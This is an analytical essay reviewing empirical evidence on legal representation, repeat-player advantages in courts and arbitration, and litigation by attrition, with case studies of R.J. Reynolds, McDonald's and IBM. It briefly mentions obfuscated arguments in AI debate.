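In recent years New York City has introduced free lawyers for poor tenants one area at a time, which allows a much larger comparison. In *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*, Cassidy and Currie use court records from 2016 to 2019 to track outcomes as the programme spread. They report that tenants who gained a lawyer were less likely to face a judgment giving the landlord possession of the home, owed less money and faced fewer eviction warrants. According to Princeton University's press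 release, *How a program in NYC made a 'huge difference' for poor tenants* (2022), the effect on the number of evictions carried out was not statistically significant across the whole sample.

These results broadly agree with those of Seron and colleagues in the same city more than twenty years earlier. They also come from an ordinary public programme rather than a small group of closely supervised volunteers. But the areas that got the programme first were not chosen at random. Caspi and Rafkin add that a programme in one area can affect landlords and tenants in the next, which would distort comparisons between the two.

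More results may come from Tulsa, where researchers randomly offered free lawyers to residents facing eviction in two areas with high eviction rates. The study ran from 2020 to 2024, but the researchers registered it only afterwards (AEA RCT Registry, *Legal Aid in the Eviction Context*, 2025), so the registration does not prove that they chose their measures of success before seeing the data.

### Why the experiments disagree

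Being offered a lawyer usually has a smaller effect than having one, because some people don't take up the offer and some who get no offer find help elsewhere. Suppose a lawyer raises anyone's chance of winning by 20 points. If 60 percent of people who get an offer end up with a lawyer, and 40 percent of people who get no offer do too, the offer raises the average chance of winning by only 4 points. Researchers can't measure the effect of having a lawyer by comparing people who had one with people who didn't, because those who take up an offer probably differ from those who don't.

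In the unemployment experiment, about 39 percent of the claimants without an offer found help elsewhere, which may have hidden some of the benefit of representation. If 95 percent of those with an offer used it, the offer raised the share with representation by 56 percentage points. The upper limit of 16 points for the effect of an offer would then allow a benefit of almost 29 points from having a representative. But this does not explain why Seron and colleagues found a large effect and Greiner and Pattanayak did not, because the New York lottery increased representation by about the same amount, 52 points.

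A more likely explanation is that the unemployment claimants needed lawyers less. Almost three-quarters of those without an offer won anyway, so there was less room for improvement. They had all called the office for help, which suggests they were fairly capable and motivated. In about half of the cases, the employer had dismissed the claimant and therefore carried the burden of proof. The judges also questioned witnesses themselves, and the students asked only what the judge had left out.

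Active officials may also explain the result in the Massachusetts Housing Court. Tenants there went straight to a housing specialist, who predicted how the case would turn out and pushed both sides to settle. If that failed, the judge also urged them to settle. J-PAL suggests that this may have left the lawyers little influence, and mentions the lawyers' style as another possible reason. The lawyers in the District Court were aggressive and confrontational, according to a presentation by Greiner and colleagues. The two experiments differed in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference mattered.

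However, a helpful judge does not always make a lawyer unnecessary. The court had chosen the three judges in Seron and colleagues' experiment partly because they were willing to help people without lawyers, yet the lawyers still made a large difference. The lawyers may have done much that a judge could not. They worked out how much rent the tenant owed, negotiated time to pay and argued with the welfare office when it had failed to pay its share. A judge can ask a tenant good questions but is unlikely to chase up a missing welfare payment. The results from Memphis are consistent with this, since lawyers there achieved much more while they had a source of money to draw on.

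### From lawyers to resources in general

The experiments in New York and Memphis show that legal help can change the outcome when the merits are the same on average. Unequal legal help therefore causes some of the difference in outcomes between strong and weak parties in these courts, and selection cannot explain all of it. This is stronger evidence for Galanter's argument than any comparison of win rates, but legal help is only part of what he meant by resources.

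Nearly all of this evidence compares having no lawyer, or very little help, with having one lawyer. The first few hours of legal work are probably the most valuable, because they prevent a tenant from missing her hearing or overlooking an obvious defence. A company that hires ten lawyers to face an opponent with two may gain much less from the extra help. The cases were also short and involved small sums. None resembled the injured worker's claim, in which each side must go through discovery and pay an engineer.

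The results also don't determine decisiveness, the contest model's measure of how strongly the outcome responds to relative effort. In Seron and colleagues' abstract, the odds of avoiding a judgment are about 3.7 times as high for tenants with a lawyer. This implies that a lawyer multiplied the tenant's effort, relative to the landlord's, by about 3.7 if decisiveness is 1, or by almost 14 if it is 0.5. The experiment did not measure effort, and either figure is plausible for a tenant who would otherwise have done almost nothing.

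The tenants who were given lawyers in Seron and colleagues' experiment gained time, general legal skill and local experience together, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributed. The volunteer lawyers came mostly from corporate law firms and knew little about housing law, but legal aid staff who worked in that court helped them plan every case. The experiments also left in place any advantages landlords had from writing the lease and from earlier precedents.

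Results may also differ when everyone has a lawyer, because the other side has time to adapt. *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) found that advertised rents in New York rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years of the right to counsel. An experiment with a few hundred tenants cannot measure such a response because it is too small to cause one.

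Finally, a better result for the tenant is not necessarily a more accurate one. A lottery makes the two groups' cases equally strong on average, but it does not show who deserved to win. A lawyer who proves that the landlord ignored a broken boiler and a lawyer who delays a justified eviction may both count as successes in the data. To tell them apart, researchers would need to combine random assignment with an independent judgment of each case, like the judgments Studdert and Mello's experts made of malpractice claims.

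## Does repeated litigation help apart from money?

Epp distinguished the effect of resources from that of repeat play, but neither win rates nor the eviction experiments could separate the two. Studies of appellate lawyers and of private arbitration offer a better chance. Researchers can count how many earlier cases each lawyer has argued, and in arbitration they can count how often a company returns and check whether it gets the same arbitrator again.

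### Experienced lawyers on appeal

*Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (Szmer, Songer and Bowie, 2016) analysed federal appeals from 1997 to 2002 and drew on interviews with more than 60 federal appeals judges. Its index of lawyer quality combines how many earlier federal appeals the arguing lawyer had worked on, whether that lawyer had attended one of fifteen elite law schools, and how many lawyers the party had on the case.

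Stronger parties did have better lawyers by this measure, as Galanter had assumed. The federal government's legal teams scored about one standard deviation higher than individuals' teams in similar cases. Other parties fell in between, and big companies scored only slightly higher than small ones, which is surprising if getting good lawyers depends mainly on money. The government's strength was experience. Its median lawyer had worked on 19 earlier appeals, compared with 5 for large corporations' lawyers, who were more likely to have attended an elite school.

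The side with better lawyers also won more often. A judge was 8 percentage points more likely to vote for an appellant whose lawyers' advantage over the opponent's was one standard deviation above average than for one whose lawyers' advantage was one standard deviation below. The difference fell to 4 points once Szmer and colleagues allowed for the types of party involved, so about half of the apparent effect of lawyers may come from other differences between the parties. Some of the remaining 4 points may arise because good lawyers can choose promising cases.

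The quality of the lawyers explains very little of the federal government's success on appeal. A judge was 37 percentage points more likely to vote for the appellant when the government was appealing than when it was not involved, or 36 points after adjusting for the quality of the lawyers. When the government was defending an appeal, a judge was 8 points less likely to vote for the appellant, or 7 after the same adjustment.

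Nearly all the judges agreed that the government's lawyers were good, but several thought its choice of appeals mattered more. One pointed out that public defenders, who represent poor people accused of crimes, often argue well too. The figures support the view that the choice of appeals mattered more, since the government had a much larger advantage in the appeals it brought than in those it defended. But careful selection does not seem to explain the success of other strong parties. In cases without the federal government, stronger parties had an advantage only when defending, and did no better than weaker ones when they brought the appeal.

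The evidence on experience itself is inconsistent. Szmer and colleagues tested the three parts of their index separately. When they controlled for every type of party, the number of lawyers and their law school predicted success, but experience, measured by earlier appeals, did not. When they controlled only for whether the federal government was involved, experience predicted success and law school did not. The number of lawyers, the part of the index closest to money, predicted success in both versions, but it may also reflect how important or promising a party thought its case was.

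An index like this cannot measure trust, which some judges thought important. One said he appreciated that government lawyers often pointed out the arguments on both sides. This trust resembles the trust that the Solicitor General earned in the Supreme Court, and it depends on repetition, because a lawyer who will soon appear before the same judges again has more to lose by misleading them. Researchers disagree about how much of the government's advantage in the Supreme Court comes from experience. Szmer and colleagues cite a 1998 study by McGuire in which the advantage disappeared after he controlled for the lawyers' experience, and a 2012 study by Black and Owens in which the advantage remained.

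### Employers in arbitration

In arbitration, a private alternative to court, the parties help choose the person who decides their case, whereas litigants in court have little say over their judge. Many employment and consumer contracts commit the worker or customer to arbitration before any dispute arises. Arbitrators usually earn a fee only if the parties choose them, so they have a financial reason to please a company that arbitrates often. The company can also learn which arbitrators suit it, and courts rarely overturn arbitrators' decisions.

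Early research did not find a general bias towards employers. Bingham (1995), in *Is There a Bias in Arbitration of Nonunion Employment Disputes?*, reported that employees recovered a larger share of what they claimed than employers did. Bingham, who now publishes as Lisa Amsler, later compared repeat players with other employers in *Employment Arbitration* (Amsler 1997). The paper used 270 awards from 1993–94 and counted an employer as a repeat player if it appeared in more than one. Repeat players won more often. Employees who won against them recovered 11 percent of what they had claimed, compared with 48 percent against other employers.

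A California disclosure law later made much larger samples possible. Colvin (2011), in *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration*, used it to collect 3,945 cases handled nationwide in 2003–07 by the American Arbitration Association, a large provider of arbitrators. Arbitrators decided 1,213 of them, and most of the rest settled.

| Employer and arbitrator | Employees won | Average award, counting losses as zero |
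|---|---|---|
| Employer with one case | 31.6% | $40,546 |
| Employer with several cases, arbitrator it met once | 18.6% | $19,146 |
| Employer with several cases, arbitrator it met more than once | 12.0% | $7,451 |

Colvin and Gough (2015), in *Individual Employment Rights Arbitration in the United States*, studied 2,802 awards from an eleven-year period. They found that employees did worse against employers who were repeat players, and worse still when the employer had more than one case with the same arbitrator.

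Three explanations could account for much of this:

- Large employers may screen cases better. If they treat staff more fairly, or have internal procedures that resolve good complaints early, the claims that reach an arbitrator will be weaker.
- Repeat players may be better at selecting arbitrators who tend to favour employers.
- Arbitrators may favour repeat players because they want to be chosen again.

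Screening would help an employer whichever arbitrator heard the case, so it could explain why employees did worse in the second row than in the first. Colvin reasoned that it would not explain the lower win rate in the third row, which pointed to one of the other two explanations. But an employer with fifty cases is much more likely to meet the same arbitrator twice than an employer with two. If the largest employers also screen best, repeated pairings will tend to involve weaker claims even if every arbitrator is neutral.

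The third row has another possible flaw. Suppose all arbitrators are alike, find for the employee 17 percent of the time, and lose an employer's business whenever they rule against it. An arbitrator who gets a second case from an employer must then have ruled for that employer in the first. If every employer-arbitrator pair in the row had two cases, employees would win none of the first cases and 17 percent of the second, or 8.5 percent overall, even if no arbitrator was biased and no employer was skilled at spotting friendly ones.

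Colvin's figures do not fit this explanation. Employees won 11.4 percent of the second and later cases across employer-arbitrator pairings, and his totals imply that they won about 13 percent of the first cases, not close to zero. Arbitrators whom employers used repeatedly seem to have favoured those employers from the start, as one would expect if employers knew whom to pick or if arbitrators tried to make a good first impression. But both figures rest on about a hundred cases.

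Colvin's data also give limited evidence about the effect of money without repeated litigation, because employees very rarely arbitrate twice. Employees who earned less than $100,000 a year won 22.7 percent of their cases, and those who earned between $100,000 and $250,000 won 31.4 percent. The better-paid employees could presumably afford better lawyers, but they may also have had different kinds of claims, and most of the decided cases had no record of the employee's salary.

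### Do companies improve with practice?

If experience helps, a company should do better in its fiftieth case than in its fifth. Chandrasekher and Horton (2019) tested this in *Empirically Investigating the Source of the Repeat Player Effect in Consumer Arbitration*, a draft they marked as preliminary and incomplete. They used disputes between consumers and companies that the American Arbitration Association handled in 2010–16. Arbitrators decided 4,570 of these disputes, and consumers won a third of those.

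Only the largest repeat players had a clear advantage. Fourteen companies, including AT&T and American Express, had more than 100 cases each and together accounted for over a third of all disputes. Consumers were 21 percentage points less likely to win against one of these companies than against a company with a single case. Repeat players with fewer cases did no better than companies with only one.

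Chandrasekher and Horton then compared each company's later cases with its own earlier ones. This removes the effect of differences between companies that stay the same over time, such as size or industry. They found no sign that companies did better as they gained experience, and concluded that repeat players probably win because of their lasting characteristics.

They acknowledge two limits to this test. Many of the companies had arbitrated for years before 2010 and may already have learned what they needed to know. The relevant experience may also be that of a company's lawyers, who could have handled hundreds of cases before the company had its first.

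Another limit is that the result is evidence only against learning by practice, not against repeat play in general. Many of the advantages Galanter described come from expecting more disputes, and a company can expect them before its first case. A bank that foresees a thousand disputes has reason to draft its contracts carefully, keep good records and resist small claims from the beginning. An arbitrator who hopes for more work also has reason to please the bank from the beginning. These advantages need not grow between the fifth case and the fiftieth, so the test would treat them as part of the company's identity.

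### Choosing from a random list

In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025) found a better way to isolate skill in choosing arbitrators. They studied nearly 5,000 disputes between American investors and their financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers, runs these arbitrations. For each place on the panel, a computer draws a random list of arbitrators. Each side strikes out some names and ranks the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined ranking gets the place.

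Suppose a list has ten arbitrators, numbered from 1 (friendliest to the industry) to 10 (friendliest to investors), and each side may strike four. If both sides know the arbitrators, the firm strikes 7 to 10, the investor strikes 1 to 4, and either 5 or 6 decides the case. If the investor knows nothing about them and strikes four at random, the firm still strikes 7 to 10, so the arbitrator comes from 1 to 6. The average position is then 3.5 instead of 5.5, even before the firm uses its rankings.

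Egan and colleagues first estimated how generous each arbitrator was, compared with others who decided similar cases at the same time and place. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation less generous awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

For 536 cases they also had the full list of names from which the firm and the investor chose. Arbitrators of below-average generosity were about 50 percent more likely to be chosen than the others. If both sides had been equally well informed, generosity should have had no effect. Screening cannot easily explain the gap, because the comparison is between arbitrators on the list for the same case, so the strength of the investor's claim was the same for all of them.

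An arbitrator who tended to get weak cases might still look ungenerous. Egan and colleagues checked for this using the distance between each arbitrator's home and the hearing, which affects who takes a case but should have little to do with the arbitrator's sympathies. Their estimates barely changed. They also found that the firms' advantage fell by more than half after 2007, when FINRA replaced unlimited strikes with a limit of four per side on each list. This is what one would expect if the advantage came from knowing whom to strike.

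Knowledge of arbitrators plausibly gives firms an advantage that comes more from repetition than from wealth. Investors and firms can both study the past awards that FINRA publishes, but a firm can use what it learns in every later case, while an investor would have to do the same work for a single claim. Firms reportedly keep private lists of arbitrators to strike. However, the evidence that more experienced firms got friendlier arbitrators than less experienced ones is only modest.

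The investor's knowledge seems to matter more. Investors who hired a lawyer specialising in these disputes got arbitrators whose typical awards were about 8 percentage points higher than those of arbitrators who heard investors without a lawyer. Wealth may explain some of this difference, since the lawyers were not assigned at random.

### The wish to be chosen again

Comparing arbitrators cannot show whether all of them favour the industry. If every arbitrator cut awards by a tenth to avoid being struck from the list of candidates, the differences between them would look much the same. Egan and colleagues therefore built a model in which each arbitrator has a view of what award is fair but can depart from it to get more work. In the model, firms, unlike investors, can see which way an arbitrator leans.

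They estimated that appointing arbitrators without either side's input would raise the average award by about $60,000. About 60 percent of this, or $36,000, would come from removing the effect of the firms' skill in striking names. The other $24,000 would come from ending arbitrators' competition for work, which makes the whole pool more favorable to the industry. Even an investor who knew every arbitrator could not avoid the effect of that competition. The $24,000 estimate is less certain than the $36,000 one, because nobody can observe what arbitrators would have awarded if they did not care about being chosen again.

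The model also suggests that raising arbitrators' pay would harm investors, although some people had proposed it to help them. Doubling the pay would reduce the average award by $45,000, because each appointment would be more valuable and arbitrators would have more reason to please the firms.

Competition among arbitrators should have the opposite effect when both sides are well informed. An arbitrator who leans either way then risks being struck, so it is safest to stay near the middle. Egan and colleagues cite earlier studies of arbitration between unions and employers that found arbitrators largely interchangeable. A union may have far less money than the employer, but it comes back as often and can learn as much about the arbitrators. This suggests that repeat play can make up for some lack of money, at least in choosing who decides, but it does not show that unions do equally well in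 the hearing itself.

An experiment could separate all three explanations more directly. An arbitration provider could appoint arbitrators by lottery in a random half of its cases and let the parties choose in the other half. Any advantage repeat players gained from choosing arbitrators would disappear in the lottery cases, while any advantage from screening would remain. To measure the effect of arbitrators wanting to be chosen again, the provider would also have to put some of them on a separate roster, assign their future work only by lottery, and see whether their awards rose.

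### People who are often arrested

Someone who is arrested repeatedly has long experience of the courts but lacks the resources of a full repeat player. Such a defendant may know the procedure, the judge and the prosecutor as well as a company's lawyer knows the local arbitrators, but can do little with that knowledge.

The prosecutor decides which charges to bring and which to drop, so the defendant cannot keep weak cases out of court. A defendant facing prison also cannot treat one conviction as an acceptable loss in a long series. An insurer gains from a reputation for fighting every claim, but officials mostly remember the defendant's arrests. A public defender may be highly experienced and trusted by the court, but has to take clients with weak cases, while the prosecutor can decline to pursue weak cases.

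Lempert's observation that repeat defendants do worse than first-time defendants fits this account, but it does not show that experience is useless to them. Courts can lawfully sentence defendants more harshly because of their criminal records, which may hide a small benefit from knowing how the system works. To find such a benefit, researchers would have to compare defendants with similar records but different amounts of court experience. Few such defendants exist, because most of their court experience comes from the cases that created their records.

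## How can complexity and cost make an opponent give up?

Most of the evidence so far comes from cases that a judge, jury or arbitrator decided. A party can also win before any decision by attrition, which means making the case too costly or slow for its opponent to continue, whatever the merits. Claimants often have to pay for each stage in full or stop, because a claimant who ignores a motion or cannot pay an expert may lose the whole case. The simplest contest model omits this constraint and assumes the weaker side can always do a little less work, so it never quits.

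### When a good claim is not worth pursuing

Suppose a claim is worth $200,000 and the claimant has a 70 percent chance of winning at trial. On average, a trial would bring her $140,000. If she still has to spend $60,000 to complete the trial, continuing is worth $80,000 to her, and she can refuse any settlement below that.

Now suppose the defendant raises her costs by $90,000. She would have to spend $150,000 to win an average of $140,000, so she would lose $10,000 on average by continuing. If the defendant knows this, it has no reason to pay her anything, even though her chance of winning at trial is still 70 percent. In general, if p is her chance of winning, J the value of the claim and C the costs she still faces, she should continue only if pJ is greater than C. A defendant can therefore defeat her threat to continue by raising C, even if it cannot lower p.

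She may have to stop sooner than this if she runs out of money. A contingency fee removes this problem, but her lawyer then has to do the same calculation with only a share of the award. If he pays all the costs and takes a third of the award, he can expect about $47,000 from a trial. A defendant can therefore make the case unprofitable for him by pushing the remaining costs above that, even though the claim as a whole would be worth pursuing until they reached $140,000.

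Added costs stop weak claims before strong ones of the same size. If the claimant's chance had been 20 percent, $40,000 of costs would have been enough to stop her. A company that makes litigation moderately expensive may discourage mostly weak claims. But the size of a claim matters as much as its strength. A $2 million claim with a 10 percent chance of success is worth pursuing at any cost up to $200,000, while a $50,000 claim that is certain to succeed is not worth pursuing if it costs $60,000.

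### A reputation for fighting

Exhausting an opponent can cost more than settling with her. Suppose the defendant, like the plaintiff, had $60,000 of costs ahead of it at the start. It would have paid up to $200,000 (the average award plus its own costs) to avoid a trial, and the plaintiff would have accepted as little as $80,000. If they had split the difference, they would have settled for $140,000. Spending $300,000 to make her give up would be a mistake if hers were the only claim, but it could be worthwhile if it also deterred other people with similar claims.

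| Later claims deterred | Cost of exhausting the first claimant | Cost of settling all the claims instead |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | $140,000 |
| One | $300,000 | $280,000 |
| Two | $300,000 | $420,000 |

A repeat player that expects two more such claims would save $120,000 by fighting the first one. But if the first claimant goes to trial anyway, the defendant will pay an average of $140,000 on top of the $300,000, more than settling all three claims would have cost. The saving also depends on later claimants hearing about the fight and believing that the defendant would do it again.

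Repeat players can use the same method when they sue. In the 2000s the American recording industry sued large numbers of people for sharing music files, and almost all of them settled because a defence would have cost too much. Many of them had probably shared the files, so the settlements do not show that anyone with a good defence gave up.

Some evidence suggests that defendants consider more than the current case. Lee and Willging (2009), in *Federal Judicial Center National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey*, asked lawyers about federal civil cases that had ended in late 2008. The lawyers reported that 52 percent of defendants and 33 percent of plaintiffs had at least some nonmonetary concerns, such as precedent, reputation or similar future claims. Defendants whose nonmonetary concerns were dominant spent a median of $33,360, compared with $20,000 for those with little or no such concern.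 The question also covered court orders to do or stop doing something, so it is only a rough measure of the wish to deter other claims. A company that believes most claims against it are false also has reason to build a reputation for fighting.

### When costs come in stages

The example treats the claimant's $150,000 as a single bill, but litigants usually pay in stages. Bebchuk (1996), in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, argued that paying in stages can keep a threat to sue credible even when the total cost exceeds the expected award.

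Suppose the claimant's $150,000 is split equally over three stages, the last of them the trial, and the defendant also pays $50,000 at each stage. Once the claimant has paid for the first two, she has to spend only $50,000 more to win an average of $140,000, so her threat to go to trial is believable. She would accept as little as $90,000 and the defendant would pay up to $190,000, so if they split the difference they settle for $140,000. Both sides can foresee this before the second stage, so her threat to continue is believable then too, because she would be paying $50,000 to reach a $140,000 settlement. The same reasoning applies before the first stage. The defendant should therefore settle for $140,000 at the start, even though the claimant would lose money on average if she had to pay for the whole case.

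Bebchuk's companion paper, *On Divisibility and Credibility* (1996), showed that dividing the costs into smaller parts can help the claimant and never hurts her.

Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, reply that this result disappears if the two sides take turns making offers. Because the claimant can threaten to go on, the defendant then has to offer her what she would get by continuing, but no more. In the example, she gets $90,000 just before the trial instead of $140,000, and the difference is larger at earlier stages.

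| Point in the case | Costs still ahead of her | Settlement if they split the difference | Settlement if she gets only her minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | $50,000 | $140,000 | $90,000 |
| Before the second stage | $100,000 | $140,000 | $40,000 |
| Before the first stage | $150,000 | $140,000 | Nothing |

Schwartz and Wickelgren add that spending money early can also help the defendant, because it can make a defence believable even when that defence would cost more in total than it could save. An insurer needs this kind of defence to fight small claims.

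Even if Bebchuk is right about bargaining, his argument holds only if the claimant can pay for each stage when it comes and no single stage costs more than she expects to gain by completing it. If the trial alone cost her $145,000 and the earlier stages only $5,000, her threat would fail at the last stage and therefore at every earlier one. A defendant who wants to wear her down should therefore try to make one stage very expensive instead of adding a little to each. The defendant in the example cares only about this one claim, but a company that expects many more may refuse to settle even when the claimant's threat is believable.

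### Four ways to raise an opponent's costs

One tactic is to file many motions, because the opponent must answer each one or risk losing the point. In *Litigation Costs in Civil Cases*, a follow-up to their survey, Lee and Willging (2010) estimated that costs were about 24 percent higher for plaintiffs and 22 percent higher for defendants in cases with a ruling on summary judgment, holding other features of the case constant. Because motions are expensive for both sides, they wear down the opponent mainly when the party filing them can bear the cost more easily or can reuse a brief from an earlier case.

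Excessive document requests mostly hurt the side with more files, usually the company. A company facing an individual with few documents can demand depositions instead. In the 2010 analysis, each deposition of a non-expert witness was associated with about 5 percent higher costs for either side, and each deposition of an expert with about 11 percent higher costs for plaintiffs but no clear increase for defendants.

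A party can also answer a reasonable request with far more material than its opponent can read. Suppose a company hands over 500,000 pages and a lawyer can skim 200 an hour. Skimming them all would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work. Software can search the pages much faster, but the lawyer still has to know what to look for. If she misses the one test report that matters, the extra pages have both raised her costs and reduced her chance of winning.

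Lee and Willging's figures suggest that reading electronic documents can be a heavier burden than producing them. Plaintiffs who requested electronic documents without having to produce any had costs about 37 percent higher than plaintiffs in cases without such requests. Defendants who only produced them had no clear increase in costs. This is surprising, because companies often complain about the cost of producing documents. Cases with electronic evidence may differ from other cases in ways that the analysis did not capture.

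Delay can make an opponent give up even if it creates no extra work for them. Suppose the claimant must wait four years for her $140,000 and pays 20 percent interest on her debts. The money is worth about $68,000 to her today, compared with $115,000 to a company that borrows at 5 percent. If she has to pay $60,000 in costs first, delay alone reduces the value of continuing from $80,000 to about $8,000, unless the court adds interest to the award.

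Delay can also destroy evidence. In a smoker's lawsuit in New Jersey, the defendants asked the court to disqualify the plaintiff's law firm, and the case stopped for months while the two sides argued over the request. The judge rejected it in August 1990 and allowed the lawyers to record the plaintiff's testimony, but the plaintiff died later that month, before they had recorded it. Both sides had agreed to the original pause, so the delay does not prove that the defendants were stalling.

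### Exhausting the opponent and confusing the judge

Complexity can help a party in two ways. It can exhaust the opponent, who then gives up before the judge or jury hears the whole case. It can also confuse the judge or jury, who then cannot tell who is right even after a full hearing. A claimant with enough money can keep going, but her money won't necessarily prevent the confusion. Hiring three more engineers may help her answer every technical point the defendant makes and still leave the jury with more testimony than it can follow.

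Confusion tends to favour the side that does not carry the burden of proof. If a claimant's chance of winning falls from 70 to 40 percent because jurors cannot follow her engineer, the average value of her claim at trial falls from $140,000 to $80,000. After $60,000 of costs, only $20,000 is left, so a smaller increase in costs will now make her give up. Sometimes the defendant carries the burden instead. In English libel law, a defendant who says that a damaging statement is true has to prove it, so doubt about the facts helps the claimant.

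AI debate faces a version of this problem in obfuscated arguments, which are known to contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate.

### The tobacco memo

Mike Jordan, a lawyer for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, clearly described a strategy of attrition in a 1988 memo. He wrote that the company's aggressive approach to depositions and other discovery had made its cases "extremely burdensome and expensive for plaintiff's lawyers, particularly sole practitioners", according to SourceWatch's *R.J. Reynolds Son-of-a-Bitch memo*. Paraphrasing General Patton, he said the company had won by "making that other son of a bitch spend all his" money, rather than by spending all of its own.

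The memo became well known after a federal judge cited it in *Haines v. Liggett Group*. The case concerned Peter Rossi, who smoked from 1942 until he died of lung cancer in 1982. His family's representative, Susan Haines, sued several tobacco companies in 1984. The law firm Budd Larner took the case for a share of any award, under an agreement with two other firms to bring such cases jointly.

The case was still far from a verdict eight years later. Part of the delay came from a dispute over industry documents that the defendants wanted to keep secret. In a ruling excerpted by PBS, the American public broadcaster, Judge Sarokin held that the usual protection for communications with lawyers did not apply because it excludes communications that further a crime or fraud. An appeals court overturned the ruling and gave the case to another judge.

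In November 1992 the law firm Budd Larner asked to withdraw from representing Haines in a suit against the cigarette industry. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1993) records the firm's complaint that such litigation had become "an unreasonable financial burden". The firm said it had entered into thousands of contingency arrangements and had rarely, if ever, tried to leave one because of the cost. The judge refused the request. He was concerned about the harm to Haines, who had found no other firm to take the case, according to LexPlug's summary of *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc*.

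Attrition clearly worked on the lawyers, whose limit was much lower than their client's, as in the example of the lawyer with a one-third share. But no court had decided whether Haines had a good claim. Smokers' claims were also hard to win at the time, partly because jurors tended to blame smokers for their own choices, so the firm's expected award may have been small to begin with. The memo is good evidence of intent in the cases Jordan was writing about, but Haines's was not one of them, and the memo is a winning lawyer's own account of why he won. The judge's refusal protected Haines, but it may have made other firms more reluctant to take such cases, since they might not be able to leave.

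### McDonald's against two campaigners

In 1990 McDonald's sued five campaigners in London for libel over a leaflet that attacked its food and its treatment of workers and animals. Three apologised, and McDonald's dropped its claims against them. The other two, Helen Steel and David Morris, refused. They received no legal aid, because the scheme did not cover libel, and mostly represented themselves in a trial that lasted 313 days, the longest in English history, according to Statewatch's *UK*. They had to prove that the leaflet's claims were true, and the evidence ranged from nutrition to the destruction of rainforests.

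McDonald's won in part. The judge found that some of the criticisms were true. He awarded the company £60,000, which the Court of Appeal reduced to £40,000, according to *Denial of legal aid and damages award infringement of Convention*, a case report by 5RB, a group of libel barristers. Hansard (2005), the record of Parliament, shows that a minister told the House of Lords that McDonald's had spent an estimated £10 million on the case. That is 250 times the final award. Spending that much makes sense only if the company was thinking about other critics or its reputation.

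Steel and Morris then took the British government to the European Court of Human Rights. The court had previously turned down a similar complaint by a libel defendant without legal aid, but according to 5RB, it distinguished that case because of the scale and complexity of Steel and Morris's proceedings. In *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), the court held that the lack of procedural fairness and equality had also violated their freedom of expression. The government had to pay them €35,000 in compensation and €47,311 towards their costs in the European court, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports.

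Attrition may explain why three of the defendants apologised, though they may also have doubted that they could prove the leaflet's claims. It failed against Steel and Morris, who had little money to lose and were unusually stubborn, like the reckless one-shotter Galanter described. They lost partly on the merits, but nobody can say how much the merits contributed. The Strasbourg court ruled on whether the trial was fair, not on which statements they could have proved with proper lawyers. Because Steel and Morris had the burden of proof, every subject too complicated for two amateurs to master counted in favour of McDonald's.

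### The government against IBM

Even a government, which should be much harder to exhaust, can drop a case after years of litigation. In January 1969 the United States sued IBM, accusing it of monopolising the market for general-purpose computers. The trial began in 1975, and the judge had not ruled by January 1982, when William Baxter, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, dropped the case and called it "without merit".

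If Baxter was right, the case ended on its merits, though only after thirteen years. But the officials who had brought it and kept it going had thought it worth pursuing, and Baxter belonged to an administration that was generally more sceptical of such cases. A government does not run out of money as an individual does, but its lawyers change jobs and elections change its priorities. IBM's interest in defending itself stayed the same. The computer market had also changed so much by 1982 that breaking up the company would have achieved less than it might have in 1969.

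IBM therefore benefited from the length of the case, but that does not show that IBM caused it. The government made accusations about many products and years of conduct, and took about three years to present its evidence. Of the three cases, this one is the weakest evidence that a defendant won by attrition.

### How common is attrition?

Famous cases are a poor guide to ordinary ones. The best broad evidence is Lee and Willging's survey of lawyers, which received 2,690 replies, a response rate of 47 percent. In cases with some discovery, the median total cost was $15,000 for plaintiffs and $20,000 for defendants, while the median sum at stake was $160,000 for plaintiffs and $200,000 for defendants. Costs of this size would rarely make a good claim worthless. But one plaintiff in twenty spent more than $280,000, and one in twenty spent over a quarter of the sum at stake on discovery alone.

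Lee and Willging also asked how the cost of discovery affected settlement. About half of the lawyers on each side said it made no difference, and between a quarter and a third said it made settlement more likely. Only 2 percent of plaintiffs' lawyers and 2.8 percent of defendants' lawyers said the case would not have settled without that cost. Even those cases may not involve attrition, since evenly matched parties may also settle to save money.

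Lawyers were readier to report problems when asked about their experience in general.

| Share of lawyers who agreed | Mainly represent plaintiffs | Represent both equally | Mainly represent defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties answering discovery requests raise its cost through delay and avoidance | 64% | 53% | 33% |
| Discovery is abused in almost every federal case | 21% | 23% | 16% |
| Cost made at least one client settle a case against their wishes | 39% | 58% | 58% |
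| Cost made at least one client abandon a claim | 31% | 43% | 22% |

The last two rows show that cost puts pressure on defendants as well as plaintiffs. They do not show that such outcomes are frequent, because the questions were about "at least one" client and the typical lawyer had practised for 20 years. Some of the defendants may have paid people with poor claims to go away. *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer* (Bebchuk, 1987) explains how a plaintiff who would lose money at trial may still sue in the hope of a settlement.

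Lee and Willging were surprised by the low figure for abandoned claims among plaintiffs' lawyers. Contingency fees probably explain some of it. About 71 percent of these lawyers worked mainly for a share of the award, so their clients did not have to pay to continue, and the lawyers could turn down expensive cases at the start. Lawyers who represented both plaintiffs and defendants mostly charged by the hour, and they were the most likely to have seen a client abandon a claim.

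About 36 percent of plaintiffs' lawyers also said that discovery in their case had produced too little information, while 7.5 percent said it had produced too much. Overwhelming an opponent with documents may therefore be much less common than withholding them.

The survey probably misses many of the people who give up because of cost. Lee and Willging left out cases that ended within 60 days, and they did not survey people without a lawyer. They also excluded asbestos lawsuits, a field where Jordan's tactics were reportedly common. Someone who never sues because she cannot find a lawyer does not appear in any survey of closed cases.

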